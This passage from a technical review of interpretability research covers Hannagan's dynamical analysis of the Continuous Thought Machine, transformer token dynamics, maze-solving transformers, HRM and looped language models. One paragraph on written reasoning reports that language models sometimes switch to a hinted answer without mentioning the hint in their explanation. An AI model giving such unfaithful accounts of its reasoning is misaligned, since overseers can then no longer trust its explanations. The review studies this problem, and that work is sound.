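Hannagan also replaced every image's query with the average query for that tick. The resulting attention maps had a cosine similarity of 0.936 to the real ones. This is weaker evidence of a close match than it seems, because attention weights are never negative, which tends to raise their cosine similarity. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and their reverse, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), have a similarity of 0.76.

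His forecasts of the next attention map are more convincing because he compared them with the assumption that attention doesn't move. He made each forecast by adding an average change, the same for every image, to the image's current query. The method needs the current query and predicts only one tick ahead, so it doesn't predict the whole scan from the photograph alone.

### What the travelling wave is

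Hannagan explains the wave as the movement of the fixed point. He ordered the neurons by when their activity peaked, then by when the corresponding components of the fixed point peaked. The two orders largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When the neurons are plotted in the fixed-point order, their activities and the fixed points show the same wave.

The match is almost inevitable if the fixed point nearly equals the next state, and Hannagan says that it follows largely from the lag. Sorting also contributes to the picture, because arranging neurons that peak at different times by their peak time always produces a diagonal band, even if the neurons are unrelated. A stronger test would order the neurons using one set of images and plot their activity on another. The large share of common motion suggests that the wave would still appear.

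The neurons' peak times have a standard deviation of 15.0 ticks, close to the 14.4 expected if the peaks were spread evenly over 50 ticks. So the neurons peak at different times throughout the run instead of rising and falling together. But the activity does not pass through the network as a single wave front, because the two leading patterns of change over time account for only 38% of the variance in the fixed point's path.

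The wave also does not appear to follow the attention schedule. The strongest correlation Hannagan found between combinations of the two was 0.52. Unrelated data would exceed 0.54 one time in 20, so this is no evidence of a link. Interventions on the queries support the same conclusion. When he froze the query at its first value, the fixed point kept 97% of its motion. When he substituted queries from another image, the curve moved about a third of the way towards the other image's curve, but its individual steps mostly kept their original direction.

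The frozen-query test also shows that the wave reveals little about the answer. Accuracy fell by a third, but the fixed point moved almost as much as before, so the drop would be hard to detect from the amount of movement.

The chain of one-way influences does not explain the wave either. A neuron's place in the chain is unrelated to when its activity peaks or to the phase of its activity (the correlation with phase is 0.01). According to Hannagan, one reason is that the network has a different Jacobian at every tick, so no single chain could organise activity over the whole run. Another is that amplification affects only the small gap between the state and the fixed point it is approaching, while most of the activity depends on where that fixed point is. He computed these correlations on only 16 images, but they are so close to zero that the chain is unlikely to explain the wave.

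Calling the wave a moving fixed point therefore doesn't explain why it moves through the neurons in a particular order. Nobody knows what in the recurrence and its memory produces that order.

### Why certainty rises

Over the 50 ticks, the network's average certainty rises from 0.48 to 0.95, with most of the increase in the first ten. This rise could come from the network gathering evidence as it looks around, or from all the class scores growing by the same factor. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a certainty of 0.24. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a certainty of 0.60, although the classes keep the same order and relative scores.

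Hannagan separated the effect of the synchronisation memory from that of the current state. At each tick, he calculated how the network's certainty would change if only the state changed, and if only the memory updated. The memory accounted for the whole rise in certainty up to the network's most certain tick, while changes in the state slightly reduced certainty. He then ran three tests on 512 images.

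In one test, the memory received the same 50 states in random order. Certainty changed at intermediate steps, but final accuracy was 72% with either order. This confirms the synchronisation formula's implication that order hardly affects the final result when a network has almost no decay.

In another experiment, he froze the state partway through and let the memory keep adding the frozen state. Freezing it after tick 4 raised final certainty from the normal 0.95 to 0.98 but reduced accuracy from 73% to 28%. Freezing it after tick 10 or 20 left certainty roughly level but reduced accuracy to 2–3%.

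This is the most revealing of the tests. The memory can become more certain by adding the same state repeatedly, even though the repeats add no new evidence. Larger scores would be justified if every tick brought new, independent evidence, just as ten independent witnesses deserve more confidence than one.

The collapse in accuracy also shows that a state can contain information the network can't use. A probe identified which of 50 classes an image belonged to from the state at tick 10, with about 86% accuracy. When the network's readout was given that same state repeatedly, it was almost always wrong about the 1,000 classes. The tests used different numbers of classes, but the gap is so large that the readout evidently depends on a combination of different states.

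The third test rescaled the class scores to the same overall size at every tick. Certainty then no longer rose gradually, but stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 from the first tick onwards. Hannagan concludes that the rise is better described as a growing gain than as accumulating evidence. The square root in Darlow and colleagues' synchronisation formula is a likely source of this gain. Hannagan's paper instead writes the memory as a plain average, under which steady activity would not make the scores grow.

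The early ticks do improve the answer, however. At tick 4, the predicted class still differs from the final one for 38% of images. This falls to 18% at tick 8, 12% at tick 16 and 8% at tick 40. Most answers settle within the first ten ticks, but the median image reaches its highest certainty at tick 39, so the tick of highest certainty is a poor guide to when the answer settled.

Users can save computation by stopping the network at a certainty threshold. The threshold can still separate easy photographs from hard ones, but it partly measures how long the network has been running. Sakana AI says the model's reasoning is interpretable because it thinks through problems step by step. A rising certainty curve is weak evidence of such a process, because a network that had already chosen its answer could produce the same curve.

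On CIFAR-100, Darlow and colleagues found that their networks were most certain either early or late in the run, whatever the total number of ticks, and suggested that the networks might follow two different processes. The growing gain may also help to explain this pattern. Growing scores could produce the late peaks in certainty without a second process, but they would not explain the early peaks.

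### Smaller networks

Hannagan repeated the analysis on two networks with 128 neurons, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 84% | 72% |
| Largest eigenvalue (median) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Greatest stretch in one tick (median) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| Greatest stretch in one tick (maximum) | 0.77 | 3.06 | 74 |
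| Change in accuracy with frozen queries | none | +0.3% | −34% |
| Change with another image's queries | none | +0.2% | −7% |

All three networks have attracting fixed points that move during the run. The MNIST network amplifies displacements at none of its fixed points, and the CIFAR-10 network does so at only about one in ten. Training strengthened the one-way influences in every network, but they became strong enough to amplify displacements at a typical fixed point only in the ImageNet network.

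The small networks do not use the changes in their queries, since one fixed query works as well as a sequence. They do need some attention to the image, because flattening or removing that attention lowers accuracy. Attention plots would be especially misleading here, because a researcher might see attention shift over a photograph and infer a strategy, even though stopping the shifts does not change accuracy.

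Certainty also rises differently across the three networks. On ImageNet, the movement of the state never contributes noticeably to the rise. The state does move in a direction that makes the answer more certain until about tick 5 on CIFAR-10 and about tick 17 on MNIST. After that, the memory accounts for the rest of the rise in both networks.

Hannagan plausibly attributes the amplification and the attention schedule to scale, but the networks also differ in their data, their front ends and how they choose pairs of neurons for synchronisation. The small networks use all 136 pairs among 16 neurons, while the ImageNet network uses thousands of random pairs covering nearly all of its neurons. Training networks of several sizes on the same images would show which difference matters.

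### How far the findings reach

Hannagan studied one network trained on ImageNet, using a sample of the validation images. Separate training runs on parity produced different patterns of attention, so another ImageNet run might produce a different schedule or a weaker chain. The sample is large enough for the main results, since the 95% interval for accuracy with borrowed queries (64.6% to 70.4%) is well above the interval for frozen ones (45.0% to 51.1%).

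Darlow and colleagues presented their network at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Hannagan's analysis is still a preprint, and no reply or independent replication seems to have appeared. He describes the part that mixes the neurons' activities as a single layer, while Darlow and colleagues report 16 layers. His reconstruction reproduces the network's next state almost exactly, so the mistake is probably in one of the descriptions and not in the analysis, but a replication should check it.

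The findings also concern only classification and may not hold for mazes. Photographs can share a schedule of queries if the network needs the same kinds of features from each. Two mazes require different routes, so a network that works out its route by moving its attention should fail when it receives another maze's queries. If it still solved the maze, its attention trace would not be the procedure that Darlow and colleagues take it to be.

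## Comparison with transformers

Researchers developed many current interpretability tools for transformers, which can also solve mazes and classify photographs. A fair comparison with the Continuous Thought Machine starts by identifying which parts of the two kinds of network correspond.

### Layers and ticks

A transformer also updates a running state. Its skip connections make every layer add to each token's vector:

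h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l holds the vectors of all tokens after l layers, and F_l represents the attention and feed-forward parts of the next layer. Researchers call the running sum h_l the residual stream.

The main difference between layers and ticks is that each layer has its own weights, as the subscript on F indicates. An explanation of the second layer therefore does not carry over to the third, and a transformer cannot run for more layers than it was trained with. The Continuous Thought Machine uses the same weights at every tick and can run for more ticks than it did in training. Because the weights are shared, an explanation of one tick could cover all of them, although the network's changing memory complicates this.

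Skip connections make a transformer's state easier to follow in one respect. If the first layer adds 3 along some direction and no later layer adds anything along it, the 3 is still present at the end. The Continuous Thought Machine recomputes all its activities at every tick, and in its ImageNet version the direction that marks a class changes during the run. A probe trained at one layer of a transformer is therefore more likely to work at another layer than a probe trained at one tick of the Continuous Thought Machine is to work at another tick.

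The Continuous Thought Machine produces an answer at every tick. Researchers can get similar intermediate answers from a transformer by applying its final readout to earlier layers, but those layers are not ordinarily trained to produce answers.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Since a residual network can approach a differential equation as its layers multiply, a transformer might too. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat layers as time and tokens as particles that attract one another. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at roughly the same length, so the particles move on a sphere:

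dx_i/dt = Proj( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), where a_ij = e^(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k e^(β x_i·x_k)

The projection is the same as in AKOrN. The a_ij are attention weights, and a larger β makes each token attend more strongly to tokens that resemble it.

In three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0, all tokens eventually gather at a single point from almost every starting arrangement. On a circle, the proof covers only small and very large β. When β = 0, the equation on a circle is Kuramoto's with equal natural frequencies, so the tokens gather for the same reason that identical oscillators synchronise.

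The time this takes depends heavily on β. For two tokens separated by an angle φ, the equation reduces to

dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ)))

The gap between tokens 90° apart closes at 1 radian per time unit if β = 0, but at only 0.013 if β = 5. For tokens 10° apart, it closes at about 0.17 in both cases. With a large β, similar tokens therefore merge quickly, while distant groups hardly affect each other.

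Geshkovski and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations, where the tokens soon formed a few clusters that then merged in pairs over a much longer time. The researchers could not explain the intermediate stage mathematically, but later papers cited in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) study it.

They also checked a trained language model, ALBERT, which, unusually, uses the same weights in every layer. On one paragraph from Wikipedia, the token vectors became more alike over its 24 layers, and more alike still when they ran it for 48. This agrees with the theory, but the test covered only one paragraph and one model. The theory also leaves out the feed-forward layers, uses a single attention head and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity.

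The particle view predicts the overall shape of the activity, but not which tokens will cluster or what a cluster means. It does imply a limit on useful computation, because the network can no longer distinguish the tokens once they are all at the same point. Complete synchrony causes the same problem in an oscillator network.

### Features, patches and circuits

To find out what a particular state represents, researchers often begin with probes. A probe can only look for quantities that someone has already thought of, which is one reason for using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state h as a sum of a few features from a long list:

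f = ReLU(W h + b), h ≈ Σ_k f_k d_k

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, d_k is the direction of feature k, and f_k is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. The researcher then tries to name each feature by looking at which inputs activate it.

Activation patching, the test suggested earlier for parity networks, means copying part of the state from one run into another. Hannagan did this to the Continuous Thought Machine by replacing its attention queries for one photograph with those from another.

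Circuit tracing follows a computation through several layers by finding which components write a feature and which later components read it. In large language models, researchers often first replace parts of the network with sparse features. The resulting diagram describes the modified network, and only interventions on the original model can confirm that it applies there too.

### Transformers with an editable maze

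The closest parallel to the claim that the Continuous Thought Machine builds a map comes from transformers that solve small mazes. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) found that the geometry of such a model's token vectors correlates with the layout of the maze, but attempts to change the models' behaviour through directions found by linear probes had little success.

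Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two six-layer transformers with about 19 million weights each. The models read a maze as text that lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, separated by semicolons, and then gives the start and the target. They write the route one square at a time. One model uses learned position codes and solved 96.6% of its mazes. The other uses rotary codes, which represent the distance between tokens, and solved 94.3%.

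In the first layer, some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the two squares named just before it, and appear to gather the information about each connection at the semicolon's position. Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the states after that layer. The autoencoder represented each 512-number state with about 20 to 30 active features out of 2,048, and replacing the states with its reconstructions did not change the models' behaviour.

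The rotary model had a single feature for each connection, while the other model had two, one for semicolons in general and one for the particular connection. This could explain the earlier trouble with probes, because a direction found by a probe would mix the two features. The features also matched what the attention heads write, so two independent methods gave the same account.

The researchers tested this account by switching features on and off. In one example, they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, and the model planned its route as if the connection existed. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In the model with learned position codes, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did, because the test mazes contained more connections than that model could handle.

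Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible reason is that the names of the two squares remain in the text, where later layers can attend to them again. Blocking attention to those names as well would show whether the models use them as a backup.

These interventions are better evidence for an internal map than anything published on the Continuous Thought Machine's mazes, where the attention plots suggest a search but do not establish a map. But the transformer receives its maze as a list of connections, so having one feature per connection is close to copying the input, whereas the Continuous Thought Machine has to extract the layout from pixels. The analysis also covers only the transformer's first layer, so although researchers can alter its map, they have not explained how it finds the route.

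### The same tools on a state that keeps evolving

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, or HRM, allows a direct test of whether these tools work on recurrent states. It consists of two transformer modules with 27 million weights in total, which it applies repeatedly to the same puzzle. The low-level state z_L changes several times for every change in the high-level state z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

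Here x is the encoded puzzle. One step consists of several such cycles, and the model can take up to 16 steps. Its answer comes from z_H.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compares HRM with other networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A transformer that made a single pass got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. HRM and two transformers that repeat their layers improved over 16 steps, and one of those simpler transformers solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so repetition matters more than HRM's division into two levels.

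They then tried three tools on HRM:

- **Patching** located the solution. Replacing z_H with the state from another Sudoku shifted the answer towards that other puzzle. On 30 × 30 mazes, replacing z_L from the fourth step onwards lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing z_H had little effect until the last step.
- **Probes** read the presence of rule violations, the correctness of each cell and the validity of a path with about 90% accuracy at the final step. Removing the probes' directions from the state did no more damage than removing random directions.
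- **Sparse autoencoders** found features whose removal had larger effects. But removing the 50 top-ranked features was no more harmful than removing 50 random ones.

Patching was the method that transferred best from transformers. Probes found information about the whole path in both states, but patching showed that the intermediate path depended mainly on z_L. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state instead of concentrated in a compact set of features.

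On Sudoku, setting z_H to zero at only the last step lowered cell accuracy by 26.0%, while setting it to zero at every step lowered accuracy by 19.3%. The effects at separate steps are therefore not additive and cannot be treated as shares of the computation.

Sparse features controlled the maze transformers but not HRM, and recurrence may not be the reason. Spies and colleagues edited features representing facts about the input, at the tokens where the network first assembled those facts. Rodrigues and Kang looked for quantities that depend on the developing solution, which may be harder to isolate in any network. A useful control would apply the same feature test to the repeated transformers and to a transformer with separate layers that can solve the same puzzles.

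Removal tests face a particular problem in recurrent networks, which can rebuild what the researcher removes. The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues and the Sokoban network both did this. A small effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher repeats the removal at every step.

### Does HRM refine its answer or guess?

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution step by step. Ren and Liu (2026) analyze fixed points in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and reach a different conclusion.

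HRM's designers assumed that its state stops changing once the answer is correct. This assumption justifies a training shortcut that computes the gradient through only the latest step. Ren and Liu tested the assumption on Sudokus with one row or one cell missing. HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed even when a single cell was blank. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this problem and raised accuracy on very hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

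On those hard puzzles, the average error fell smoothly from step to step. On individual puzzles, the error dropped quickly at first, then stayed level for many steps before falling suddenly to zero, if it ever did. Averaging hides these sudden falls because they happen at different steps. Suppose four puzzles each have 20 wrong cells until they are solved at steps 2, 5, 9 and 12. Their average error falls from 20 to 15, 10, 5 and 0, although no puzzle ever has 15, 10 or 5 wrong cells.

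Some runs settled on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu interpret these false fixed points as boards that have fewer conflicts than similar boards but still have at least one. They say HRM appears to guess, because it settles on the first fixed point it reaches. Combining the additional training data with more guesses, made by using altered versions of each puzzle and several trained models, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

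Much of the evidence for refinement is averaged, so it does not rule out sudden jumps. Freezing z_H early lowered cell accuracy by 9.1%, and freezing it later lowered accuracy less. Refinement or sudden jumps could produce this result, because more puzzles are already solved at later steps.

Researchers could test this better on single puzzles by replacing HRM's state during the level stretch with one from the level stretch of an unrelated puzzle, then counting the steps still needed. The swap should make little difference on average if the network is making separate guesses, but the network should need more steps if it has been building up a partial solution.

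The Tiny Recursive Model makes part of this process easier to see. It replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network that updates two states in turn. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the model, shows that one state decodes to the current proposed grid, while the other does not decode to anything sensible. The first state shows what the model would answer, but the reasons for that answer may be in the second. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that merging the two states into one lowers performance on hard Sudokus by 15.5 points. In contrast, Rodrigues and Kang found that repeated transformers with one state do about as well as HRM.

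Mazes are weaker evidence on whether these models work in steps. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model solves most 30 × 30 mazes within the first few steps, and HRM's routes largely settle after the first. Neither model seems to need dozens of steps to follow a route from start to finish. But both models mark the route, which is easier than listing its moves, as the Continuous Thought Machine has to.

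A step can also contain a lot of computation. With the settings in *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model runs three cycles in each step. Each cycle updates one state six times and, in the standard design, the other state once. That makes 21 passes through two layers, or 42 layers per step. The model could search within a single step without the search appearing in any of the answers between steps.

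Settling also does not guarantee a correct answer. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes that such models' answers can depend on when the loop stops. Some newer models learn to settle at fixed points that represent solutions, but even a model that always settles can settle on a wrong board. Halting time, like AKOrN's energy, still helps to predict which answers are right. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes a method that solved 97% of the hard Sudokus by running several models and keeping the answer of the first to halt. However, neither halting time nor energy explains how a model found its answer.

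### Dynamical tools for transformers and state-space models

Fixed-point analysis also applies to transformers that repeat their layers. Looped language models, such as Ouro (1.4 and 2.6 billion weights), pass each token through the same group of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that these models often settle, with each block of layers in the loop reaching its own fixed point.

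In a loop of two blocks, for example, the first might turn x into 0.5x + 1 and the second might turn x into 0.5x. Starting from 0, the blocks output 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.63, 1.31 and 0.66, and their outputs approach an alternation between 1.33 and 0.67. A plot of every block's output would show an oscillation even when the state after each complete loop hardly changes. Researchers therefore need to compare states at the same point in the loop.

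The same study found that each pass through the loop often resembles the whole sequence of stages in a comparable transformer without a loop. It also found that models with stable loops behave more predictably when they run for more passes than they did in training. Extra passes do not necessarily add reasoning steps. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a review of work on looped models, calls the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought mixed and dependent on depth.

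A transformer whose layers all differ has no single update rule, so researchers cannot look for its fixed points in the usual way. They can still compute the Jacobian of each layer, multiply these matrices together and find which small changes grow most by the last layer. The singular values of the product measure this growth, but its eigenvalues could be misleading, as they are for the Continuous Thought Machine.

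State-space models lie between recurrent networks and transformers. In Mamba, as Razzaq and colleagues explain, the input sets the parameters of the state's update. In simplified form, one number in the state follows

x_k = a_k x_(k−1) + b_k u_k

where u_k is the input and both a_k and b_k depend on it. Because the rule is linear in x, each input's contribution to a later state can be calculated exactly. If the first input adds 2 and the next two values of a are 0.5 and 0.8, then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 of it remains after the third input. The calculation resembles reading an attention weight. It covers only one layer, however, and does not explain why the network chose those values of a. Liquid networks and the Continuous Thought Machine allow no such simple calculation, because their updates are nonlinear in the state.

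### Written reasoning and hidden ticks

A transformer that writes out its reasoning leaves a trace that anyone can read. If it computes parity by writing the running sign after each value, a reader can check every entry. The reader can also change one entry and let the model continue, which doesn't require access to the weights. If the model relies on the text, all later signs should flip. If they stay the same, it must be getting the answer another way.

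Researchers disagree about how faithfully such text reflects the computation that produced the answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question. Language models sometimes switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their explanation. The text may also be accurate but incomplete, because the model computes through many layers between one word and the next.

Reasoning traces are also hard to interpret. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reading them by hand is subjective and may miss subtle patterns, and it proposes an automatic method for sorting the steps into types. Such a method shows what kinds of steps appear, but not whether the answer depends on them.

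The Continuous Thought Machine writes no text, so researchers look at its attention plots and its answers at each tick instead. These can also be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. The unnecessary attention shifts in Hannagan's two small networks are like a written explanation that the model did not use.

Reasoning written as text is easy to read and edit but may be incomplete. A recurrent network's full state contains everything the network carries from one tick to the next, but people need tools to read it. In HRM, the most readable quantities were not the ones that mattered.

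### Evidence by family

The table gives the main evidence about each family's internal workings. The grades are those introduced at the beginning: picture, probe, prediction and intervention.

| Family | Task | Size | Main evidence | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks with known fixed points | Storing three bits; judging reviews | 1,000 neurons for the three bits | Intervention: removing one plane of the state stops the network handling negation | A second group found the same usual solution for the three bits |
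| Neural ODEs | Simulated physical systems | 32 to 1,362 weights | Prediction: motion from new starting points | Several groups, each with its own systems |
| Liquid networks | Driving and simulated control | 19 neurons for driving | Probe: readable conditions for single neurons | Several studies with different measures |
| AKOrN | Sudoku | 10,368 oscillators | Prediction: low energy marks correct boards | None known |
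| Continuous Thought Machine | ImageNet | 4,096 neurons | Intervention: frozen and exchanged queries | None known |
| Continuous Thought Machine | 39 × 39 mazes | 32.0 million weights | Picture: attention follows the route | Same laboratory, in a successor model |
| Recurrent Sokoban network | Sokoban | Three layers, three ticks per move | Intervention: edited plans | Two groups, which disagree about search |
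| Maze transformers | Mazes up to 7 × 7 | 19 million weights | Intervention: added connections | Two models, one group |
| HRM | Sudoku; 30 × 30 mazes | 27 million weights | Intervention: exchanged states | Two groups, which disagree about refinement |
| Looped language models | Text | 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights (Ouro) | Prediction: stable loops extend reliably | Mixed results on hidden reasoning |

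The tasks and methods differ, so the table does not rank the families by how easy they are to understand. Even the three sets of mazes are not comparable. Spies and colleagues' transformers receive a list of connections between squares and output a route one square at a time. HRM receives a grid and marks the squares on the path. The Continuous Thought Machine receives an image and outputs up to 100 moves at once. No published study applies the same probes and interventions to all three on the same mazes.

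The research on parity has the same gap. Regan and colleagues compared their models only by error, and their transformers have no working solution to examine alongside those of the recurrent models.

Image classification is a better task for comparing how interpretable these networks are, because they can reach nearly equal accuracy on it. Regan and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes, with the same frozen image features and about a million weights each. The transformer reached 89.5%, the Continuous Thought Machine 89.4% and the LSTM 89.7%. Researchers could train the same probes on all three, swap parts of each network's state between photographs, and measure which network's behaviour these methods predict best.
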